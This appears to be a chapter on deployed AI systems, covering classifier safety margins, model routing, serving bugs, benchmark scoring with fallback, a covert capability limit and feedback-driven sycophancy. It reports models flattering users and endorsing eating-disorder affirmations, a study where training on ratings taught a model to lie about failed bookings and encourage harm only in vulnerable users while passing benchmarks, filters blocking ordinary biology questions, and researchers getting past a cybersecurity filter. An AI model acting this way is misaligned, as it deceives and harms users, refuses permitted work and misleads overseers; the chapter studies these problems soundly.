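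Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It calls this range of requests the safety margin. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through. The margin makes harmful requests less likely to pass as harmless, and someone who gets slightly past the boundary will usually reach only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release, and expected the false positives to frustrate users.

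The filter for biology was broader still, and at first blocked almost everything on the subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the reasons. The company's tests indicated that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Useful and dangerous research can also look alike. Making a live vaccine requires growing the germ that causes the disease, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic also estimated that building a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

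These reasons fit the formula for the best threshold. The threshold is lower because *H* is enormous for a biological weapon, and because sending a flagged request to another capable model instead of refusing it makes *B* smaller. But the company chooses the threshold even though false positives hurt users, and many users disagreed with its choice.

### Complaints from users and researchers

Security researchers were among the first to object to Fable's filters. The Context's *Fable's Guardrails Are Blocking the Security Researchers Who Want to Use It* (2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force, who said the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of biology questions that went to Opus 4.8 "sometimes comically" broad. The Interconnects post *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety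 fables* called the filters "quite sensitive" and potentially frustrating, but said they were within Anthropic's rights and consistent with the company's views. It objected more strongly to separate safeguards on requests about developing frontier AI models.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test, measured the false positives behind the complaints about biology. The tester took 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and gave them to both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

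| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5 (of 15) |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Fable 5's filters blocked 43 of the 120 questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The filters blocked more questions in high-school biology than in virology, the more dangerous subject, though with only 15 questions each the difference could be due to chance. Anthropic had said that Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests, but in this test, which ran Claude Code from a script, a blocked question produced an error message. The tester points out that one such error can halt a larger automated job.

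The 36% of questions blocked in this test and Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions can both be correct. Most people probably never ask Fable 5 about biology, so an average over all sessions doesn't show how badly the filter affected those who did. A biology teacher, for example, might have been unable to use the model at all.

The computer security exam questions asked for general knowledge, while Palmiotti was describing practical tasks, which may be why the result seems to contradict Palmiotti's experience. The tester suggests that the cybersecurity filter may screen for code and operations, which would explain why it let textbook questions through.

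### The stricter filter of June 30

On June 12, three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred access for foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. The model had then identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

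Anthropic considered the danger small. In its own tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It classed the work as routine defence that its safety margin happened to block. It still worked closely with the government to train a new classifier, and announced on June 30 that the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The controls ended the same day, and users regained access on July 1.

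The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, as Anthropic acknowledged when it announced the change. The company puts debugging in its "benign" category, so blocking something it thought posed little risk also affected programmers with no interest in security. The decision makes more sense if the aim was also to reassure the government, whose controls had made the product unavailable to all its users.

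### Narrower filters, August to November 2026

On August 7, Anthropic replaced the biology filter. The company had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and had asked internal and external experts for comments. It then built new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful content and research that could be misused. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

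Fable 5 could now explain lab results and symptoms, answer students' questions and help doctors and nurses more with clinical work. It still passed requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, by then the newer Opus 5, so professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for research or drug development.

Anthropic attributes the reduction in fallbacks to a classifier that distinguishes harmless questions from risky ones more accurately. The 85% figure alone can't confirm this, because it measures only how often the filter acted. Raising the old classifier's threshold would also have reduced fallbacks, but it would have caused the classifier to miss more harmful requests.

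Fable 5.1 followed in September with changes to the cybersecurity filter. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of this drop came from a change of policy rather than from the filter getting better at telling requests apart. Fable 5.1 was allowed to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, a use that helps defenders most. The filter still blocked searches for flaws in compiled programs, because attackers more often have only those.

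The system card gives more direct evidence that the filter had improved. Anthropic sampled real cybersecurity sessions with older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, though more than Opus 5's. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because the newer model was better at hacking. Fable 5.1's filter also flagged essentially all the examples in Anthropic's test of harmful requests, so that test can't show how close the filter is to failing on harder cases.

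Some customers had been looking for alternatives by then. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*). Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting conservatively and would improve the filters over time.

The current version, Fable 5.2, came out on November 9. In early tests across Anthropic's products, it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If nearly all blocks were in these two fields, the figures imply that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity.

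Including the earlier reductions, Fable 5.2 may block roughly a sixth as many cybersecurity requests as Fable 5 did in July, and about a tenth as many biology requests as at launch. These estimates are rough because Anthropic measured the reductions in different ways. The company says the new filters are as robust as Fable 5.1's.

Fable 5.2 still blocks requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. Opus 4.8 answers the flagged cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers the flagged biology requests.

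Better classifiers may not solve this remaining problem. A security consultant and a criminal can send exactly the same request to test a server, and Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that they differ only in who is doing the work and with whose permission. A filter that reads the text cannot reliably detect either, so the company checks the users instead. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions in their field. Researchers whose organisations have not gained access still get their answers from an older or less capable model.

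## What happens when the system chooses which model answers?

Sending a flagged biology question to an older model is one form of routing. Routers also choose between models to save money or time, or to spend more computation on harder questions. The product usually keeps the same name whichever model replies, so users may not know that the choice has affected the accuracy or safety of their answer.

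### When a stronger model is worth the cost

A router should send a request to the stronger model when the expected gain in quality is worth more than the extra cost:

*v*(*q*₂ − *q*₁) > *c*₂ − *c*₁

Here *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the probabilities that the weaker and the stronger model give a good answer, and *v* is the value of a good answer. The terms *c*₁ and *c*₂ cover the money spent on using each model and can also include the user's waiting time.

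Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens at launch, twice the price of Claude Opus 4.8. A request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens would cost 4.5 cents with Fable and 2.25 cents with Opus. If a good answer is worth $1 to the shop, Fable is worth using when it raises the chance of a good answer by more than 2.25 percentage points. It probably wouldn't do that for a question about opening hours, but it might for a disputed refund with a long history.

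The router has to estimate both probabilities before either model has answered. If it overestimates how hard a question is, the company wastes money. If it underestimates the difficulty, the user gets a worse answer and may never learn that a better one was available.

Some systems let the weaker model answer first and pass the request to the stronger model only if a check finds the answer inadequate. If the weaker model costs *c*₁ per request, the stronger one costs *c*₂, and a share *p* of requests is passed on, the average cost is *c*₁ + *pc*₂. This is cheaper than always using the stronger model when *p* is below 1 − *c*₁/*c*₂. With Opus and Fable, that threshold is one half, and the cost of the check lowers it.

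Routing for safety needs different criteria, because a better answer to a dangerous request can do more harm. A less capable model is the safer choice for a request to write ransomware. The best choice for someone in distress is the model that handles such conversations most carefully, even if it is slower.

### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, as a group of models with a router. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model, gpt-5-main, for most questions and a slower one, gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before answering harder ones. The router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once users reached their usage limits, smaller "mini" versions took over. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promoted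 the router as a solution to ChatGPT's confusing list of models.

OpenAI continually trained the router on signals from real use, including when users switched models, how often they preferred particular responses, and measured correctness. Users who switch to the slower model have probably noticed a poor answer, so switching is unlikely to reveal wrong answers that users believe. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* notes that OpenAI did not disclose the router's architecture or training methods, so outsiders couldn't tell how much each signal counted.

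The two models differed in safety as well as accuracy, as these results from the system card show.

| Test | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions answered correctly without web search | 46% | 55% |
| Hallucination rate on the same questions | 47% | 40% |
| Safe output on attacks seeking help with non-violent crime | 93.4% | 99.5% |
| Sycophancy score (lower is better) | 0.052 | 0.040 |

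On the attacks, gpt-5-main produced unsafe output 6.6% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 0.5%. If a router sent 80% of such prompts to gpt-5-main and the rest to gpt-5-thinking, the system would produce unsafe output about 5.4% of the time. Reversing that split would lower the rate to about 1.7% without changing either model. The router can therefore affect a system's safety even if nobody designed it as a safeguard.

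The router malfunctioned on launch day, according to *Sam Altman Addresses GPT-5 Rollout Issues, Brings Back GPT-4o for Users*. OpenAI had also removed older models, which upset users who were attached to their style and personality. Within a week, the menu that the router was supposed to replace was back. On August 12, Altman announced "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" settings, which let users rely on the router or bypass it, and iAfrica reported that paying subscribers could also use GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3 again.

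The new system led more people to use reasoning models. According to The Decoder, their use rose from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. These figures don't measure how often the extra reasoning improved an answer.

In November 2025, OpenAI moved part of the decision into the models. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that GPT-5.1 Instant could decide when to reason before answering, while GPT-5.1 Auto continued to choose between Instant and Thinking. Willison (2025) found the new arrangement even more confusing than the original.

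On December 11, OpenAI stopped automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan, and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* emphasised the savings, while The Decoder pointed out that reasoning models can take minutes and most users don't want to wait. Both explanations fit the rule above, since the stronger model is more expensive and slower.

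Automatic switching continued in other forms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help page from June 2026, describes a system that could move a request from Instant to Thinking, with a setting to turn this off. According to OpenAI's guide for business customers, companies could also send their staff's automatic reasoning requests to a smaller model, Thinking mini.

By autumn, OpenAI had returned most of the choice to users. Its page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a slider that paying users can use to set the amount of reasoning and a "Think" option that free users can select for harder questions. The page describes automatic extra reasoning only as a setting in the Business plan. ChatGPT can still change models when someone reaches a usage limit. For example, it automatically switches a subscriber on the $200 plan to GPT-5.6 Thinking once they use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance.

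Users can't always verify which model replied. In August 2026, people on OpenAI's forum reported that a GPT-5.5 mini model was answering requests for GPT-5.6 while the interface still showed the newer model's name. They inferred the switch from the answers they got. A reply in the thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, said a team was looking into it, but the thread doesn't establish the cause.

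### Routing emotional conversations

In late September 2025, OpenAI began testing a second kind of routing in ChatGPT, for safety. It was designed to detect emotionally sensitive conversations and switch them to gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI considered its best model for high-stakes safety work. Bellan (2025), in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, linked the change to incidents in which ChatGPT models had validated users' delusions. OpenAI was also facing a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenage boy who had talked with ChatGPT for months. The company gave itself 120 days to improve the system.

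Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the router considered each message separately, so a conversation could move to another model for one reply and then return. ChatGPT named the active model only if the user asked, so users had to suspect a switch before they could confirm it. Turley was responding to complaints from people using GPT-4o, many of whom had chosen that model over GPT-5.

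Users found that the router also reacted to messages that showed no distress. The Decoder described one user's technical review, in which harmless emotional or personal messages often went to a stricter model called "gpt-5-chat-safety", as did questions about the model's persona or awareness. Some users found this patronising and objected to the lack of notice. The review covers only one person's tests, so it can't establish how common these false positives were.

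OpenAI soon improved the default model as well. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 3 update that reduced responses falling short of its standards by 65% to 80%. CIOL's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions* reported that sensitive parts of conversations would go to the updated GPT-5 Instant, which could reply faster than a reasoning model. A better default model also makes the router's mistakes less serious, because a message the router misses still gets a fairly careful answer.

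The Decoder reported that the December change also ended the routing of distressed users to reasoning models on the free and Go plans. It is unclear whether a separate safety router still runs on other plans. OpenAI later emphasised, in explaining how ChatGPT handles sensitive conversations, that an ordinary-looking request can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. A router that checks one message at a time would miss the risk in a question about the height of a bridge, for example, if the only signs of distress came ten messages before.

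### Requests sent to the wrong servers

Routing also determines which computers run the chosen model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

| Bug | Began | Main fix | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers set up for very long contexts | August 5 | September 4 | Sonnet 4 |
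| Unlikely words or characters appeared in answers | August 25 | September 2 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| A fault in choosing the next token | August 25 or 26 | September 4 and 12 | Haiku 3.5; probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

The first bug initially sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had prepared for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which unintentionally sent many more short requests there. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

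About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. A small error rate can affect many people when heavy users send many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.992⁴⁵).

The errors clustered on particular users because Anthropic's routing is "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered a request, the same server was likely to handle the follow-ups. Some users therefore got a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. The rate of misrouting also varied by platform. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

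The second bug came from a faulty configuration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain Thai characters. Anthropic undid the configuration change and added a test for unexpected characters.

The third bug was harder to understand. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the serving software then picks one. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. In December 2024, engineers had found that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they had added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in the approximate method, which sometimes produced completely wrong results,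 depending on how many requests the chips were processing together and how the model was set up. Even turning on debugging tools could change whether the fault appeared. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline in quality partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Averages can also hide a problem that affects few requests. Suppose the wrong server lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would then lower average accuracy by 0.16 points, and misrouting 16%, as in the worst hour, would lower it by 3.2 points. On a benchmark of 500 questions with about 80% accuracy, the standard error is 1.8 points, so even the larger drop might look like chance variation.

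Users' complaints were hard to interpret too. The three bugs overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the problems looked like random variation. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the failures. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, the staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change.

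Anthropic responded by developing tests that better distinguish working from broken software. It also decided to run quality tests continuously on the live systems, where they could catch a routing error that a test on a correctly configured server would miss.

### Scoring a model that hands over some questions

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, independent testers had to decide how to score questions that its filters blocked. Anthropic's apps automatically passed these questions to Opus 4.8. Developers using the API got a refusal unless they turned on fallback. Claude Code also switched models automatically, but it recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

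In *Claude Fable 5* (2026), Vals AI, a company that tests models, says it chose fallback because of frequent refusals, especially on questions related to biology and cybersecurity. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* also reports the scores with every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallback and 55.56% without it, which moved it from second place to 94th.

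The 37.6-point difference must come from questions that Fable's filters blocked and Opus then answered correctly. If the two models were about equally accurate on the questions they answered, the filters blocked roughly 40% of the test. Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because most of its tasks didn't involve the blocked subjects.

The two GPQA scores describe different products. The higher score estimates how often a person using Anthropic's app would get a right answer, whichever model gives it. The lower score estimates how often a developer would get a right answer from the API with fallback turned off. Neither measures how much science Fable 5 knows, because the filters prevented it from answering many of the questions.

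Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, included the fallback answers in its results. Fable 5 came first on its index of ten benchmarks with a score of 64.9, about 5 points above the best model from any other company. Opus 4.8 answered at least part of about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. Anthropic's figure for ordinary sessions is under 5%.

Fallback usually makes Fable's advantage over Opus look smaller. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, Fable 5 scored 53%, more than 7 points above Opus 4.8, even though Opus handled 9% of the tasks in Fable's run. If Opus did equally well on those tasks in both runs, Fable's lead on the other 91% must have been at least 7.7 points (7 ÷ 0.91). On ProgramBench, a programming test, Fable's filters blocked the tasks altogether, so a Fable user with fallback would get Opus's performance. Mowshowitz reported scores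 of 79% to 88% for Opus 4.8 and 84% to 93% for Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable.

Testers can also count only the tasks that the model completed without fallback. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, reports this count alongside a combined score.

| System | Tasks Fable 5 completed alone | All tasks, including fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 in Claude Code | 22.8% | 22.0% |
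| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 23.8% | 24.0% |

Opus 4.8 in Claude Code passed 15.8% in the comparison with the tasks that Fable completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that Fable's filters diverted to Opus. The evaluators said Fable refused about 35% of tasks, but that share would give a combined score of about 21.0% at these pass rates. They may have counted refusals and diverted tasks differently, so the exact split is uncertain.

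The scoring method also made a large difference in one test of Fable 5.1. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives results for SRE Bench (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running). Opus models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The numbers of tasks passed and the last score in the next table were calculated from Vals AI's published percentages.

| Scoring method | Tasks passed | Score |
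|---|---|---|
| Include fallback answers | 60 of 262 | 22.9% |
| Count tasks with fallback as failures | 28 of 262 | 10.7% |
| Leave out tasks with fallback | 28 of 67 | 41.8% |

The filters determined which 67 tasks remained, and these may have been easier than the others. The highest score therefore doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would pass 42% of the full test without the filters. Rescoring every other model on the same 67 tasks would make the comparison fair, but it would measure ability only on work that the filters allow.

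A filter can also stop a task after the model has done much of the work. In biology tests of Fable 5.1, LatchBio found that most refusals on several benchmarks came after the model had started its analysis. In the median case, it had run four commands. LatchBio recommends turning on fallback to another model so that users don't lose this progress, but the final result then combines work by two models, and no scoring method can neatly separate their contributions.

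The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic required all users of the model to let it keep their requests and answers for 30 days.

These scores also go out of date when Anthropic changes the filters. For example, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter in August, which would probably have raised Fable 5's GPQA score with fallback turned off, even with the same weights.

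### Hidden limits on AI development

Fable 5 originally had another safeguard that gave testers no refusals or log entries to count. According to its system card, the product would give weaker help with "frontier LLM development" (work on the most advanced language models) without telling the user. The card's examples were building systems for a model's initial training, spreading training across many computers, and designing AI chips.

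Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage. Fable would not hand these requests to another model. Anthropic instead listed three ways to limit its effectiveness:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors are lists of numbers added to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a particular direction.
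- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often in an adapter.

An adapter is part of the model under the definition that Sun and colleagues proposed, so someone whose request triggered the third method could have been using a different model under the same name.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would be affected (0.03 ÷ 0.1). The true share was probably lower, because companies that build large models are likely to be heavy users, but it could still have been far above the overall 0.03%.

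In the system card, Anthropic says it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but such terms do little to stop the companies most willing to break them.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a later statement in which Anthropic explained why it hid the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which allowed Anthropic to release the model quickly with very few false positives.

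This reasoning accounts for how often false positives happen but not how much harm each one does. A few hidden errors can harm users more than many visible ones. A programmer who sees a refusal can ask another model, but one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may spend days looking for a fault in their own work, or build on the bad advice.

Researchers and developers objected within hours of the release. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected several of their arguments. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, called the undisclosed loss of access "appalling" and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, feared that the restrictions would hinder people who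 develop AI for research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic had said the safeguard would not affect the vast majority of coding work, but outsiders could not easily check this because Anthropic gave no notice when the safeguard acted.

Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast.ai, objected to the policy's effect on competition. Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else, so in Howard's view the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he suggested that the leading laboratory should instead stop using its top model for frontier AI work while others keep access. This would slow the leader but help its rivals catch up, including any with weaker safeguards, the outcome Anthropic wanted to avoid.

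On June 10, the day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did, and API developers would receive a reason for each refusal. The company updated the system card on June 11. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, which is consistent with its earlier argument that a visible safeguard needs a broader target.

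The change made it possible to measure the safeguard's effects. Fable 5.1 later ranked first, with 35.03%, when Vals AI tested it on five tasks in which a model does research on language models by itself. If the safeguard had been hidden, nobody outside Anthropic could have told whether a low score came from the model's limits or from deliberate interference. But the restriction remained, and Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it.

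## How does user feedback change a deployed system?

Public complaints led Anthropic to change its hidden safeguard, but most user feedback is less visible, such as a click on a thumbs-up button, a return visit the next day, or a remark the software saves for later. Feedback can change a system in four ways.

| Route | What changes | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings as a reward signal in training | The model's weights, for all users | The model's developer trains it to write replies that customers like |
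| Ratings in trials of competing versions | The version that everyone gets | The shop tries two system prompts and keeps the better-liked one |
| Stored memory | The context, for one user | The assistant saves a customer's claim that worn soles count as faults, and relies on it next time |
| Effects on the outside world | Whatever the system reads later | A customer posts the assistant's mistaken reply on a forum, and a later search retrieves it |

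Memory and outside effects can change a product's behaviour at any time, without a new release or a decision by the company. Training and trials change it more slowly, but for all users. Other trained components can also learn from users, as the GPT-5 router did.

### When a flattering answer earns more reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model using reward signals, and it can combine several of them. OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves after training.

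Suppose someone asks for an opinion of a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal, which measures quality, and 0.4 with users. A flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings carry a share *w* of the total weight, the combined scores are:

candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*

flattering: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The flattering answer scores higher when 0.8*w* is greater than 0.3, which means the weight on user ratings, *w*, is above 0.375. With 30% of the weight on user ratings, the candid answer leads by 0.68 to 0.62. With 45%, the flattering answer leads by the same scores.

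The threshold varies by question. If the candid answer leads by *m* on the main signal and the flattering one leads by *u* with users, the flattering answer scores higher overall once the weight on user ratings, *w*, exceeds *m* / (*m* + *u*). On a sum with one right answer, *m* is large. On personal advice, the main signal may barely distinguish the two answers. If *m* is only 0.05 and *u* is still 0.5, the threshold falls to about 9%. A model could therefore stay accurate at mathematics while its personal advice got worse.

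### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

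The company hasn't published its weights, but the business-plan example shows how two changes that would each leave the candid answer ahead can together put the flattering one ahead. Suppose engineers first give user ratings 30% of the weight and leave 70% on the main signal. The candid answer still wins. They then add a third signal that scores both answers equally, and take its 25% from the main signal. Leaving out the third signal, which adds the same amount to both, the candid answer now scores 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.48, and the flattering one scores 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.495.

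Pre-release tests of a new version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI staff called HH, mostly looked good. The company's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, showed nothing alarming. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried HH preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

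Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and had opened a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Managers gave good metrics more weight than testers' impressions, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

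The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT's responses. One user made up a story about diverting a runaway trolley to save a toaster, killing three cows and two cats, and ChatGPT defended the choice. Another pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the update was unacceptable and began the prompt change and rollback described earlier.

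In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Its fuller account a few days later set new rules for releases:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
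- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and lists their known limitations.

The rollback did not remove the whole problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a version from late March, called GG, to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. But Sam Altman had already written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. We can't tell from these cases how much the ratings contributed, because the people used several versions and some were already vulnerable.

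GPT-5, released that August, was less validating. In October, Nick Turley told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can thus remove user approval from the training reward and still bring it back through staff targets.

### Models trained on approval

The year before, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had produced more extreme behaviour in the laboratory. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and put it in four settings: therapy-style chats, help with bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions. Other language models simulated the users and rated the answers. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model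 to produce more answers like those rated well and fewer like those rated badly.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking task, the tool always failed, but the simulated users couldn't see the error. They gave poor ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy chats, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when a user wanted to hear that such behaviour was fine.

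Williams and colleagues then made the therapy users more realistic, so that only 2% of them rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from details of their background and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving the other 98% suitable advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, probably because few of the test questions resembled messages from the 2%.

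Two attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy chats but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, though, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

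The experiment used simulated users and small models, in settings where the researchers expected trouble. It shows that training on ratings can lead a model to identify a vulnerable minority of users, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens in real products.

Meta's experiment with real users had milder results. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart emoji from users, then used its predictions as a reward for a larger chat model. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million real prompts.

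| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. They also said "bye" more often, because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation, which made replies containing the word twice as likely to get one. The most heavily trained version began ending conversations before users had finished, sometimes saying goodbye several turns in a row. The heart predictor was also poor at distinguishing factual from false answers, and it gave proper refusals lower scores. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this, but safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts.

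Competition for a wider audience can have similar effects. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Modest gains in approval came with disproportionate increases in deception and disinformation, even when the models were instructed to stay truthful.

### The case for learning from users

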